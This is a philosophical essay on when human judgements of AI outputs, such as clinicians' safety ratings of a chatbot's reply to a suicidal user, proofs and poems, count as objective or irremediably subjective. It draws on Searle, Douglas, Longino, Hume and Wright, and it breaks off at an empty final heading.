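# Evaluating AI outputs by human judgement: when is the result irremediably subjective?

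## What does it mean to call a judged result objective?

In human evaluation of artificial intelligence, people look at what an AI system produces and record what they think of it. Mathematicians grade its proofs, clinicians rate its replies to people in distress, and companies ask their own engineers how useful they find the system. Developers and regulators then draw general conclusions from these opinions, such as that a model is safe enough to release. These conclusions look like scientific results and often guide decisions in the same way, but they depend on somebody's judgement. A common complaint is that this makes them "merely subjective". Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what "objective" means, and philosophers of science have given the word several different meanings.

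### Three outputs and the people who judge them

People can disagree about a proof, a chatbot's reply and a poem, all written by AI systems. The proof is twelve pages of ordinary mathematical prose and ends in a theorem about prime numbers. The reply is to a user who hints at suicidal thoughts by mentioning being tired of everything and giving belongings away. The chatbot answers warmly and recommends rest and a talk with a friend, but does not ask whether the user is thinking of suicide. The poem is a sixteen-line elegy for a dead father. It would be odd to treat a disagreement about a gap in the proof like one about the elegy's last line, and the reply is harder to classify than either the proof or the poem.

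A judge is a person who grades or classifies an output of this kind, and an AI judge is a model that does the same. A verdict is one judge's answer about one output, such as "safe", "4 out of 5" or "A is better than B". A finding is a general claim drawn from many verdicts, such as "this model gives safe advice". A finding can be wrong even when every verdict behind it is right, for example if the judges saw only the easy conversations.

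Judges give their verdicts in several formats. In expert grading, a specialist scores the output against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for what to look for and how to score it. A rubric for the reply might award points for asking directly about suicide and for naming a crisis service. In pairwise preference, the judge sees two outputs side by side and picks the better one. This suits the elegy, since few readers could defend a mark of 7 against a 6 but most can say which of two poems they prefer. The winner of a pair may still be bad, though. In safety rating, the judge sorts an output into a category such as "safe", "borderline" or "unsafe". Red-teamers, who try to provoke a system into misbehaving, hold the conversation themselves and often also decide whether the attack succeeded. Staff surveys are the least tied to any particular output. A company asks its researchers how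 much faster they work with a model, or whether it could do a junior colleague's job, and they answer from memory of weeks of use.

In a programmed test, by contrast, nobody has to judge the output during scoring. The program compares a model's answer with a stored key, or runs the model's code and checks the result. People made their judgements earlier, when they chose the questions, wrote the key and set the pass mark. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013; first published 2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas makes this point about rigid procedures in general. Anyone can mark a multiple-choice examination and reach the same total "once the key is made", but choosing what to count and where to put the threshold already expresses somebody's values.

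Verdicts in any format can be assessed for reliability and, separately, for validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent verdicts on the same outputs agree, and several statistics measure it. Validity is how far verdicts track the property that the judges claim to measure. Ten clinicians might all rate the chatbot's reply "safe" because none of them noticed the remark about giving belongings away. Their verdicts would be perfectly reliable but, if the user was in danger, invalid. The reverse also happens, when individual verdicts vary widely but their average is close to the truth.

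The early history of the thermometer shows that, even in physics, a reliable measurement may not be an accurate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* recounts this history, drawing on the philosopher Hasok Chang. A thermometer turns temperature into the length of a column of fluid, so its maker has to know how length depends on temperature, but finding that out requires a thermometer already known to be correct. Mercury, air and water thermometers all agree at 0°C and 100°C, because their makers fixed those points, but they give different readings in between, so the fluids cannot all expand evenly. Investigators chose air thermometers because they agreed best with others of their own type. This argument assumes that temperature has a single value at a given place and time, and it identifies at best a reliable instrument, which may not be the one that comes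 closest to the real temperature.

Judges of AI outputs are often in the same position. They can compare their verdicts with each other, but they lack an independent standard, that is, a known answer or measured outcome that does not depend on the same kind of judgement. (Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described a similar circle in laboratory work and called it the experimenter's regress.)

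### Two senses of "subjective"

People who dismiss a verdict as subjective may mean either of two things. The philosopher John Searle (1998) distinguished them in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, while answering the argument that there can be no science of consciousness because science is objective and consciousness is subjective. He replied that the meaning of "subjective" changes halfway through the argument.

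In what Searle calls the epistemic sense, "objective" concerns how people can know a claim. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective because its truth does not depend on anyone's preferences or attitudes. "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is epistemically subjective because no test independent of people's opinions and feelings would establish it. In the ontological sense, the word concerns how a thing exists. A pain in Searle's lower back is ontologically subjective because it exists only as long as he feels it, whereas a mountain is ontologically objective because it exists whether or not anyone experiences it. A claim about something ontologically subjective can still be epistemically objective. It is a fact that Searle has a pain in his back, and other people can find this out, although the pain itself exists only for him. Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, restates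 the epistemic test in terms of what investigators can settle without consulting their feelings. They can settle what Bill Clinton weighs in this way, but not whether he was a good president.

A judged result can be objective even when it concerns a subjective experience. The despair of the user who wrote to the chatbot is ontologically subjective, yet whether the user was thinking of suicide is a matter of fact, and a clinician who takes the message for ordinary tiredness may be mistaken. Anyone can likewise check the claim that "sixty readers out of a hundred said that the elegy moved them". If engineers report in a staff survey that they feel faster with a model, the survey is good evidence about how they feel. If the company then announces that they are faster, it is making a claim about working time, for which the feeling is weak evidence and timing the work would give better evidence.

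The remaining example is "The elegy is a good poem", which Searle would put with the remark about Rembrandt and Rubens. He argues for this only briefly, relying on the absence of a test. Douglas is a little more cautious in a similar case. She writes that if I liked a film and others did not, my feelings are not wrong, but they may be ill-founded, for instance because I missed the first half. A reader who skipped a stanza of the elegy can be corrected in the same way. Philosophers of aesthetics also discuss whether judgements of beauty can be objective, but philosophers of science seldom consult their work, as Inkeri Koskinen remarks with some surprise in *Values and Objectivity*. It is a further question whether two careful readers of the whole poem can disagree without either being mistaken, which is called faultless disagreement.

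### The facts themselves, and the test by others

Searle's test leaves open how people would know that they had settled something independently of their attitudes. The most natural account is that they look to the world, and a claim is objective when it describes the facts faithfully. Thomas Nagel, in a 1986 book, reached this idea in three steps. First, we recognise that things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Second, we recognise that the same things also act on each other and can exist while nobody perceives them, so their true nature need not resemble how they appear. For example, a tree looks smaller from across a field but keeps its height, and a room can feel warm to one visitor and cold to another while its temperature stays the same. Third, we try to form a conception of that true nature that doesn't depend on any standpoint. Nagel called this the "view from nowhere",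 and Bernard Williams called it the "absolute conception".

If people could describe the world as it is apart from all observers, the facts could settle their disputes, and a single description could explain why the tree looks as it does from each side of the field. The proof seems to fit this account, because whether line 40 follows from the lines before it does not depend on any reader's taste. But no observer can check such a description against the world as it is unobserved. Thomas Kuhn argued that theory shapes even what scientists see, so that one astronomer at sunset sees the sun go down and another sees the horizon come up. Pierre Duhem had pointed out earlier that a failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions at once, and that physicists need what he called "good sense" to decide which of them to give up. Koskinen reports that philosophers of science almost unanimously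 reject the account.

Douglas sets this sense aside for a more practical reason. Nobody has a way to tell whether a piece of knowledge is independent of every human knower, so calling a result objective in this sense adds emphasis but no information. That seems right here, because telling a company that its clinicians should describe the facts doesn't help it decide how far to believe them.

Karl Popper thought that science moves closer to the truth over time, but he held that its statements are objective because they can be tested "inter-subjectively", that is, by other people. By this criterion, a mathematician's proof is objective because a colleague can check it for gaps, however certain the mathematician feels. The criterion does not require agreement, so a claim that fails a fair test is no less objective for failing.

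Popper's criterion works only if another person's answer bears on whether the claim is true. This is a weakness for judged results, though his examples from physics tend to obscure it. If a second mathematician finds a division by zero in a proof, that counts against the proof. But when a second reader finds an elegy sentimental, we can't use the criterion to determine whether that reader has tested the claim that it is a good poem or just reacted to it differently. The criterion also offers little protection against an assumption that all the testers share, since each of them will accept it.

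### Rules and trained judgement

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison found that objectivity became a virtue in science only in the nineteenth century. In Koskinen's summary of their explanation, scientists influenced by Kant had stopped thinking of the observer as a passive receiver of impressions and begun to think of an active self with a will of its own. They feared that this self would "prettify" what it recorded, or tidy it to suit a theory. Their remedy was to replace the observer's discretion with a fixed routine, if possible a machine such as a camera, so that the picture depended as little as possible on whoever made it. Daston and Galison call this mechanical objectivity.

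In the twentieth century, on their account, many scientists found this approach too strict, because nobody can read an X-ray or a recording of the brain's electrical activity by rule alone. Makers of medical atlases began to defend trained judgement, the skill of someone who has seen many cases and can pick out the important pattern without being able to write down how they do it.

Rules still appeal to people as much for political reasons as for accuracy. Theodore Porter, another historian, studied British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers, and concluded that experts turn to numbers and fixed procedures when they are too weak to have their word accepted. Officials who are under suspicion, without the high standing and loyal colleagues that would let them say "trust me", have to show a calculation that anyone could repeat. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia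 of Philosophy, procedures that treat all cases alike fit badly where the cases differ, as in medicine and education.

A rubric is a compromise between these two ideals and can be written to favour either one. A clerk or a short program could score the item "Does the reply name a crisis service, yes or no?" Clerks would almost always agree on the score, but they would also give full marks to a cold, dismissive reply with a crisis service's name and telephone number added at the end. The item "Does the reply respond adequately to the risk that the user has expressed?" addresses what matters, but scoring it depends entirely on the clinician's judgement. An evaluator who sharpens the items until everyone agrees may end up with a very reliable measure of something other than what they meant to evaluate.

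### Criticism within a community

Helen Longino, writing from 1990 onwards, doubts that any individual could be objective alone, however strict the routine. Observations are evidence for a claim only given other assumptions, and usually more than one set of assumptions is defensible. Moral and political values can influence which set a researcher chooses without the researcher noticing, and people with different values are more likely to notice. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities. A community is objective to the degree that criticism can change what it believes.

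She gives four conditions. There must be recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences that give it the same attention as new results. The community's beliefs must change over time in response to criticism. Critics and the people they criticise must share some public standards, or the critics will have nothing to appeal to. Intellectual authority must be equal in a tempered sense, which allows for expertise but requires that arguments are heard regardless of the speaker's money or social position.

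Koolage, Williams and Barroso, in *An infrastructural account of scientific objectivity for legal contexts*, apply these conditions to bloodstain pattern analysis. Analysts examine the spatters at a crime scene and testify in American courts about what must have happened there. Koolage and colleagues argue that the field does not meet even Longino's minimum, and that courts should therefore not rely on it, whatever the analyst's credentials. Their reasoning applies fairly easily to AI evaluation. If a company's red-teamers report only to the company, and outsiders see neither the conversations nor the rubric, there is no venue for criticism, and the red-teamers' skill does not make up for that.

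The requirement of shared standards is the weak point in Longino's account, as Koolage and colleagues acknowledge. Critics have to argue by the standards of the community they criticise, and long-established members wrote those standards, including the ones that determine who counts as a competent critic. Strict entry rules produce an echo chamber, but without any rules the specialists lose their special standing and the discussion turns into noise. Longino hopes that a more diverse membership will keep the standards open to revision. Koolage and colleagues add their own view that a field also needs active connections to other fields that can force it to change.

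### One concept or several?

Douglas argues that "objectivity" is not the name of a single thing. She distinguishes eight senses of the word and groups them by where one would look to check them. Two concern people's dealings with the world, three concern an individual's reasoning, and three concern what groups do. None of them guarantees any other. For example, one person working alone can confirm a result by several unrelated methods, and a large group can agree unanimously while sharing an illusion. In practice the senses do support each other, and someone who calls a result objective in any of them is telling the listener, roughly, to trust it. Objectivity in each sense is a matter of degree.

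Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, thinks that this confuses objectivity with the signs of it. He argues that "objective" has one core meaning, which is that the person reporting has added nothing that distorts the report. Agreement, fixed procedures and the rest are ways of achieving objectivity or checking for it. An observer's abilities can affect a report without distorting it. In his example, a sharp-eyed and a short-sighted person watch a flock of rare birds, and good eyesight gives better access to the birds but distorts nothing. This helps explain why an expert judge's training, such as a clinician's, need not count as a subjective influence. He also requires balance. A report on a demonstration of 10,000 people that dwells on 100 rioters may be true in every sentence and still fail to be objective, and a red-team report that includes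 only the successful attacks could fail in the same way. His account is less helpful for telling a distortion from a contribution when nobody has independent access to the object, which is usually the case with AI outputs.

Koskinen (2018), in *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, looks for a common function in our uses of the word "objective". The paper proposes that to call something objective is to say that we rely on it, and that others should too, because important risks of error arising from our own imperfections have been averted. Koskinen replaces Douglas's "trust" with reliance because methods, unlike people, cannot betray trust. The risks are limited to human imperfections because results from broken equipment are worthless, but nobody would say that they lacked objectivity. The relevant risks include wishful thinking, personal quirks and biases common to a whole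 profession. On this account, a rubric, a second judge and an open debate are all precautions, and it makes sense to ask which risk each one guards against.

Koskinen (2020), in *Objectivity in contexts*, acknowledges that the proposal does not specify which risks are important or which precautions work, so it cannot by itself certify that anything is objective. Critics may feel that the word "objective" then adds nothing. Ian Hacking recommended dropping it and asking directly whether a study has controlled this or that source of error. Someone assessing a set of verdicts would ask much the same questions whether they followed Koskinen's account or Hacking's advice.

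### What the clinicians' verdict could be

Suppose that clinicians read the chatbot's reply to the user who hinted at suicide and judge it "unsafe". Douglas's eight senses of objectivity are the most convenient way to assess how objective that verdict could be, because she defined each one so that we can check whether it applies.

| Sense (Douglas) | What it requires | Could the verdict "unsafe" meet it? |
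|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the result as a tool and get dependable effects | In principle: developers change the replies that clinicians call unsafe, and fewer users come to harm |
| Convergent | Independent methods point to the same result | Yes, if evidence other than clinical opinion, such as what later happened to users, points the same way |
| Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence | Yes, and more easily if the clinicians do not know whose chatbot it is |
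| Value-free | No values enter the reasoning | No |
| Value-neutral | The judge takes a considered middle position among defensible values | Partly; the clinicians would have to know the range of defensible views |
| Procedural | The outcome is the same whoever carries out the procedure | No, as long as the verdict needs clinical judgement |
| Concordant | Competent people agree without having conferred | Yes, if they do in fact agree |
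| Interactive | Agreement comes out of argument among people who differ | Yes, if the clinicians argue it out and are not too much alike |

There are two reasons for the refusal in the value-free row. The first is that the word "unsafe" both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "dangerous technology" as an example of such a mixed, or "thick", concept. To call a reply unsafe is to predict that people who receive replies like it will come to harm more often, and to judge that the danger is greater than one should accept. The prediction is as good a candidate for faithfulness to facts as most claims in medicine, but the judgement about what is acceptable doesn't describe anything in the reply.

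The other ground is an argument Richard Rudner published in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts or rejects one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A clinician who wrongly calls the reply safe may leave people in danger. One who wrongly calls it unsafe may push developers towards chatbots that answer every gloomy remark with an emergency number, until users stop confiding in them. In Douglas's case study, pathologists had to classify tissue from rats exposed to dioxin as benign or cancerous. They disagreed over many samples, and how cautiously to classify the doubtful ones depended on which error one would rather risk.

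Richard Jeffrey suggested that in theoretical science, the scientist could report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Similarly, clinicians could estimate how likely harm is and let the developer or the regulator decide what risk is tolerable. This would make the verdict easier to examine but not value-free because, as Douglas argues, value judgements come up earlier too. Before clinicians can estimate the chance of harm, they must decide whether harm means a death, a suicide attempt, or a night of despair that a better reply would have eased.

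Hoyningen-Huene denies that Rudner's argument threatens objectivity, because a scientist who fears a mistake will demand more evidence than usual, never less. That answers the suspicion that values corrupt the evidence, but two careful clinicians who read the same reply and expect the same consequences can still give different verdicts because they fear different mistakes.

Procedural objectivity is out of reach for a different reason. It can be achieved only by replacing the clinicians' question with one that a clerk could answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the answers to the clerk's question indicate the danger to users, which only clinical judgement or evidence about outcomes could show.

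Popper's and Longino's accounts apply less to the verdict itself than to the practice around it. Other clinicians can test the verdict by reading the same reply, provided that somebody keeps the conversation and lets them see it. Longino's conditions apply to the whole practice of rating chatbots for safety rather than to one clinician's answer about one reply, so one can ask whether an outside critic has ever caused a rubric to change.

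Koskinen's question about precautions helps show when adding clinicians would improve the result. Using several judges guards against the habits of one, and hiding the developer's name guards against favouritism, but neither does much about a bias that the whole panel shares. Clinicians trained in face-to-face consultations may all underrate what a frightened person can convey in two typed lines, or all overrate how readily such a person will telephone a stranger. Crisis workers who counsel by text message, or people who have written such lines themselves, might disagree with a verdict that a hundred more clinicians with the same training would confirm.

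## When is a judgement subjective beyond remedy?

Clinicians who all trained in the same way can share a mistake, but adding crisis workers to the panel or finding out what happened to the users can remedy this. For other disputes it is hard to think of a remedy, and people who dismiss a verdict as subjective often mean that the dispute over it is of this kind. Philosophers have no settled term for such disputes, but several who write about colour, taste, morals and well-being have developed ideas that help to recognise them.

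### A working definition

We call a claim irremediably subjective if no intersubjective or instrumental check could settle it as stated, even in principle. An intersubjective check, the kind Popper had in mind, tests verdicts against other people's verdicts or criticism. An instrumental check tests them against a device, procedure or outcome that does not depend on the same kind of judgement, such as how many users were later harmed.

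The words "as stated" matter because a small change in wording can produce a different claim. Changing "The elegy is a good poem" to "The elegy is good by the standards of this year's prize jury" produces a claim that the jury could settle. "In principle" means setting aside expense, ethics and lost records. No ethics committee would let researchers send suicidal people a reply that they expected to do harm, but such a trial would have a result. Nobody can now find out whether a Roman senator ate figs on a particular morning, but the claim that he did is not subjective, because anyone at the table could have seen it.

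A story in David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), borrowed from *Don Quixote*, helps to distinguish claims that nobody has checked from claims that no check could settle. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if the cask had stayed full, though they would have had more trouble convincing the bystanders. The discovery confirmed what they said about leather and iron, but it is not evidence for or against their claim that the wine was good.

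Five questions help to decide whether a claim like "the wine is good" is still waiting for its key or could never have one:

1. Does the property consist in how judges respond?
2. When two competent judges disagree, must one of them have made a mistake?
3. Does disagreement shrink as people remove known errors?
4. Is there any route to the property besides judgement?
5. Does the concept contain a weighting of values that people may permissibly set differently?

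### Properties that consist in a response

In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts that are bound up with how people respond under certain conditions. Following Crispin Wright, another philosopher, Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, compares two statements:

- A thing is square if and only if it would look square to normal people in normal conditions.
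- A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal people in normal conditions.

Both may be true, but the explanation seems to run in opposite directions. A tile looks square because it is square, whereas a tomato is arguably red because it looks red to us. (Plato's *Euthyphro* has the same puzzle about whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them.) On this view of colour, what people see in good conditions determines which things count as red, as well as providing evidence about their colour.

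Accounts of response-dependent properties have the general form that a thing has property F if and only if, in conditions C, subjects S would give it response R. Almost any property can be made to fit this form by defining C and S in terms of getting the answer right. If C is "conditions conducive to judging shape correctly" and S is "people who can identify shapes accurately", then the statement about squares is true by definition, and shape looks as response-dependent as colour. Philosophers therefore require a description of the conditions and the people that does not mention getting the answer right. It is easy to make the same mistake in AI evaluation. "A reply is safe if and only if competent clinicians would call it safe" is empty if a competent clinician means one who can recognise a safe reply. An independent description, such as "clinicians with ten years' practice who have read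 the whole conversation", gives the statement content, but it is then no longer true by definition, because all of those clinicians might overlook a danger. Danger to the user is therefore more like squareness than redness, in that it can be present even if suitable judges would not notice it.

A response-dependent claim can still be checked if people's responses converge once they discount the distorted ones. For example, anyone can settle whether a tomato is red by having enough people look at it in daylight. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, explains how a word that people learn from appearances can come to refer to an objective feature. Speakers notice that their impressions sometimes differ, and because they want to talk about one common property, they discount impressions formed under disturbing influences. If they have an objective reason to discount those impressions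 and not others, "red" may end up referring to something as physical as the way a surface reflects light.

Hume accepted that beauty belongs to the reader's sentiment and is not a quality in the poem, but he denied that all sentiments are equal. He thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. His standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of true judges, who have good sense, delicate feeling and practice in the art, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice.

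If we choose the true judges because they admire Milton, their admiration cannot be evidence that Milton is good. Hume raised this difficulty himself and replied that whether a person has the qualities of a true judge is a question of fact, however much people may argue about it. This seems right for most of the qualities he lists. We can find out how many elegies a critic has read, hide the poet's name, or, as Hume suggested, test a palate on a mixture with small amounts of known ingredients. It is less clear how anyone would establish a critic's delicacy about poetry without looking at the critic's verdicts.

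Hume also conceded that true judges will sometimes differ because they have different temperaments or come from different periods and countries. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume called such diversity "blameless on both sides" and said that we will find no standard to resolve it. So on his account, all claims about beauty depend on people's responses, but only some disagreements about them can be resolved.

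Simon Blackburn objected to response-dependent accounts of moral goodness. If "good" means "such that normal people would approve of it", then cruelty to animals would become good if everyone came to approve of it, when surely the right conclusion is that everyone has got worse. The usual reply is to define "good" by the responses of people as they actually are now, so that the approval of later, corrupted people doesn't count. Peter Railton objected that this makes some kinds of moral change unintelligible. Evaluators face a milder version of this choice. If clinicians become more tolerant of chatbots as they get used to them, a reply they called unsafe five years ago may pass today. Evaluators who keep the original panel's standard hold the meaning of "unsafe" steady, but they also preserve whatever that panel failed to see.

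### Whether somebody must have made a mistake

Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, explains a condition from his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity* that he calls cognitive command. A subject exerts cognitive command if we can know, without looking into particular cases, that any difference of opinion about it involves a cognitive shortcoming on somebody's part, such as missing evidence, faulty reasoning or unreliable memory. He compares such differences to conflicting photographs of the same scene taken by two cameras, where something must have been wrong with one of the cameras or with how somebody used it. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, gives the example of two diners who each work out a 12% tip in their heads and get different amounts. At least one of them has made a mistake. When one of them finds sushi delicious and the smell of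 raw fish repels the other, there is no similar reason to look for a mistake.

Wright's condition exempts differences of opinion that arise from vagueness or from how much evidence people personally require. Two clinicians may put a middling AI reply on different sides of the line between "safe" and "borderline" only because nobody has said where the line is. Clinicians who fear different errors, as in Rudner's argument, may also disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. Neither disagreement is a reason to doubt that there is a fact about how dangerous the reply is.

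The opposite case is what the philosopher Max Kölbel named faultless disagreement. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) gives the example of Olivia, who thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who thinks the reverse. Both have looked long and carefully at both painters' work, and most people would say that neither is at fault.

Kölbel then gives a short proof that this is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken either way. The proof doesn't depend on painting, so it applies to every disagreement.

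Philosophers have tried several ways out:

- Realists accept the conclusion and say that one of the two women is wrong, even if nobody can discover which. A milder version adds that both may have reasoned exactly as they should. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a position of this kind. Kölbel finds it puzzling that flawless thinking should lead somebody to a false belief. If the evidence was too thin, he says, a flawless thinker would have held back.
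- Indexical relativists say that Olivia means only "I prefer Matisse", in which case she and Felicity do not disagree at all. Kölbel replies that these are different beliefs. Someone who preferred Matisse on Monday and changes their mind on Wednesday can say that Monday's belief about Matisse was false, although Monday's belief about their own preference was true.
- Kölbel himself makes truth relative to a perspective. A mistake is then a belief that is untrue from the believer's own perspective, so Olivia and Felicity can each avoid one.
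- Wright at first changed the logic. In intuitionistic logic, the proof rules out that neither woman is mistaken, but it does not follow that one or the other is.

Wright (1994) defends the last option in *Realism, Pure and Simple?* by pointing out that the same kind of proof would apply to a shade on the border between red and purple. The proof would show that when two people classify the shade differently, one of them must be wrong, but part of what we mean by calling the border vague is that either answer is permissible.

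Wright no longer thinks that changing the logic is enough, because each party still has to regard the other as mistaken. He also rejects relativism. If truth depends on who is assessing a belief, Olivia will still assess Felicity's as false. If it depends on who holds the belief, they are no more in conflict than two people reporting the weather in New York and in Scotland. His latest proposal is that in matters of basic taste, calling an opinion "false" only records one's disagreement with it, without implying that anyone has misrepresented anything.

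None of these answers is generally accepted, but the working definition doesn't depend on which is right, because it concerns what checks could settle. The realist and the relativist can both accept that no further study of the paintings will make Olivia and Felicity agree. They differ over whether there is also a hidden fact. If there is, a realist might prefer to call the matter undiscoverable rather than subjective. Wright finds such a fact hard to believe in, because we have no conception of a deliciousness that no suitably placed person could taste.

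Piazza (2005), in *Trivializing Cognitive Command*, argues that Wright's condition excludes nothing. Two people who disagree about a claim also disagree about whether the evidence warrants it, so at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. This assumes that evidence always warrants exactly one verdict, but the shade between red and purple suggests that it sometimes permits two. Whether it does so for a given AI output has to be argued case by case.

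One practical way to do this is to have each judge name the other's mistake in terms a third person could recognise without already knowing which verdict is right. "You missed the remark about giving belongings away" meets this standard, but "You have no ear for poetry" meets it only if the critic can say what the reader failed to hear.

### What happens when people remove known errors

Judges disagree for many reasons that have nothing to do with taste. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons why people label the same text differently for AI systems. Some labellers are inattentive or misread the instructions. Sometimes the instructions are incomplete. If they don't cover cases where a city stands for its government, one person labels "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place and another as an organisation. Sometimes the text lacks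 context, as when it contains a slur that members of the insulted group also use among themselves and the labeller cannot tell who wrote it. The paper distinguishes these cases from inputs it calls polyphonic, which support several valid perspectives even when the meaning is clear. Everybody understands "I hate boomers", but people differ over whether boomers are a group that can be a target of hate speech.

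Everything on this list except polyphony can in principle be remedied. An evaluator can rewrite the instructions, supply the missing context and drop careless judges, then see how much disagreement remains. If disagreement falls sharply, much of it came from error or confusion.

If disagreement does not fall, the evaluator has learned less. The remaining disagreement may be faultless, but it may also come from errors that nobody has recognised yet, or from the difficulty of the question. In the 1970s physicists argued over attempts to detect gravitational waves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Collins concluded that careers and social interests, rather than the facts, eventually ended such disputes. Even if he was right, whether a wave had passed through the apparatus was a question of fact. Hume observed that systems of philosophy and theology had risen and collapsed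 one after another, while Terence and Virgil kept their admirers throughout. If lasting disagreement proved that a subject was subjective, philosophy and theology would be more subjective than the merits of Latin verse.

Disagreement can also shrink for bad reasons, such as junior judges deferring to senior ones, or the evaluator taking dissent as a sign of incompetence and removing the dissenters. An error counts as known only if someone can identify it without looking at the verdict. Experiments in which clinicians receive training and discuss their scores have this problem.

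### Another route to the property

Nagel notes that the qualities that cause our perceptions also affect other things. Heat makes a room feel warm, but it also melts wax, whether or not anyone feels it. When a property has effects of this sort, people can look for them without repeating the original judgement. The danger in a chatbot's reply is such a property, because it would show in what users went on to do. It is much harder to name an effect of an elegy's excellence that does not depend on readers liking it, since sales and prizes also depend on readers.

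Every instrument arguably depends on judgement in the end. People had to decide which thermometers to believe, and Collins's regress applies to any new detector. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin answered Collins that experimenters can reasonably break the circle by calibrating the apparatus, eliminating possible sources of error, and building it on well-tested theory. Collins replied that what counts as reasonable is itself a social matter. An instrumental check can survive this dispute because it only has to avoid the kind of judgement it is testing. For example, whoever emptied the cask relied on sight to check a quarrel about palates.

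A more troublesome limit is that an instrument may measure only a property related to the one being judged. Finding the key confirmed that the kinsmen were right about the iron in the wine, but they could still have been wrong to call the wine good. Similarly, a heart monitor might show that the elegy affected its readers without showing that their response was merited.

One convincing example of an independent way to check a claim is enough to show that the claim is not irremediably subjective. The lack of such a check is much weaker evidence that it is, because people can sometimes correct one another by argument alone. For example, readers may have only their own judgement to tell them whether a passage in a dead author's letter is ironic, but if one reader takes it literally because they missed an allusion, another can point out the mistake.

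### Weights that people may set differently

Some causal claims use a word that makes sense only given some view of what is good. Anna Alexandrova calls these mixed claims in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), and her examples of such words include "well-being", "health" and "freedom". Gost's example is the claim that receiving a dollar contributes to a person's well-being. To test it, an economist has to decide whether to measure well-being by what people choose or by what they report, and that decision expresses a view of what it means for a life to go well.

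Values enter mixed claims in a different way from the one Rudner described. In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from cases where values help to choose between theories that fit the facts equally well, and from cases where values determine how much evidence to demand. In a mixed claim, the value is part of what the claim means, so even complete evidence would not remove it. "This reply is unsafe" is a mixed claim too, because "unsafe" both describes and evaluates.

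Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, argues against trying to keep value judgements out of the science of well-being. She describes scientists who say that it is not their job to work out what true well-being is, so they study how people's reported experiences vary with income or personality and leave the rest to others. She considers this a big mistake, partly because a correlation between income and questionnaire answers interests a government only if somebody adds that the questionnaire measures how well people's lives are going. That brings the value judgement back in, usually without anyone defending it. She would keep mixed claims and regulate them with three rules: to bring the value presuppositions into the open, to check whether they are invariant to disagreements, and to consult the relevant parties.

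The invariance rule matters most here because it shows how a claim can depend on values and still have a remedy. Suppose that judges agree on the scores of two chatbot replies. Reply A gets 8 out of 10 for noticing danger and 6 for warmth, and reply B gets 5 and 9. Let *w* be the weight given to noticing danger, with the rest going to warmth. A's total is 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 + 2*w*, and B's is 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 4*w*, so A is ahead whenever *w* is greater than one half. If every defensible weighting gives at least 60% to noticing danger, the judges can disagree about the exact weighting and still agree that A is better. If some defensible weightings give warmth more than half, "A is better" is true under some weightings and false under others, and rereading the replies will not settle it. A third reply with scores of 4 and 5 would lose to A under any weighting.

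The result then depends on which weightings are defensible, which is partly open to argument and not just a matter of taste. A clinician who gave no weight to the user's survival, for example, could not justify that choice to anyone's satisfaction. People can rule out weightings in this way even if they never agree on a single one, and a claim that holds under every remaining weighting is as settled as the scores it is based on.

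### How the answers combine

The question about mistakes comes closest to the working definition. If fully informed and competent judges could disagree about a claim without anyone having made an identifiable mistake, no check could settle it. If every such disagreement had to involve an identifiable mistake, finding the mistake would settle it. So a claim is irremediably subjective only if faultless disagreement is possible about that particular claim, not just about its general subject. For example, faultless disagreements about poetry are possible, but probably not about whether Ogilby or Milton was the better poet.

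A judgement is subjective beyond remedy only if there is also no other way to reach the answer. This condition is often easier to investigate, because a single workable instrument is enough to disprove it. It is not sufficient, as the ironic letter shows.

Judges can disagree without either being at fault because the property lies partly in their own reactions (response-dependence) or because they may balance several goods differently (permissible weights). Neither condition is sufficient for such disagreement. The redness of tomatoes depends on responses, yet people with normal vision agree about it, and reply A can win on every defensible weighting. To say that no check could ever settle a claim is still sweeping, and anyone who says it owes a reason. Pointing to a response that varies among competent people, or to a weighting they may set differently, is a much better reason than having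 failed to think of a check, which is weak evidence that none exists.

Whether disagreement shrinks is evidence about whether a judgement is irremediably subjective, but it isn't conclusive. People may keep disagreeing about a fact because some of them have made an error they haven't recognised, and they may come to agree on a matter of taste only because some defer to others.

Often nobody can tell whether a claim is uncheckable or just unchecked. Wright calls a similar predicament a quandary. We do not know what to say about the claim or how to find out, and we have no reason to think that there is a way of finding out. The claim still counts as unchecked until somebody gives a reason to think that there is no way, becauseVlacking a reason to think that there is one is not enough.

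### Could everything be checkable, or nothing?

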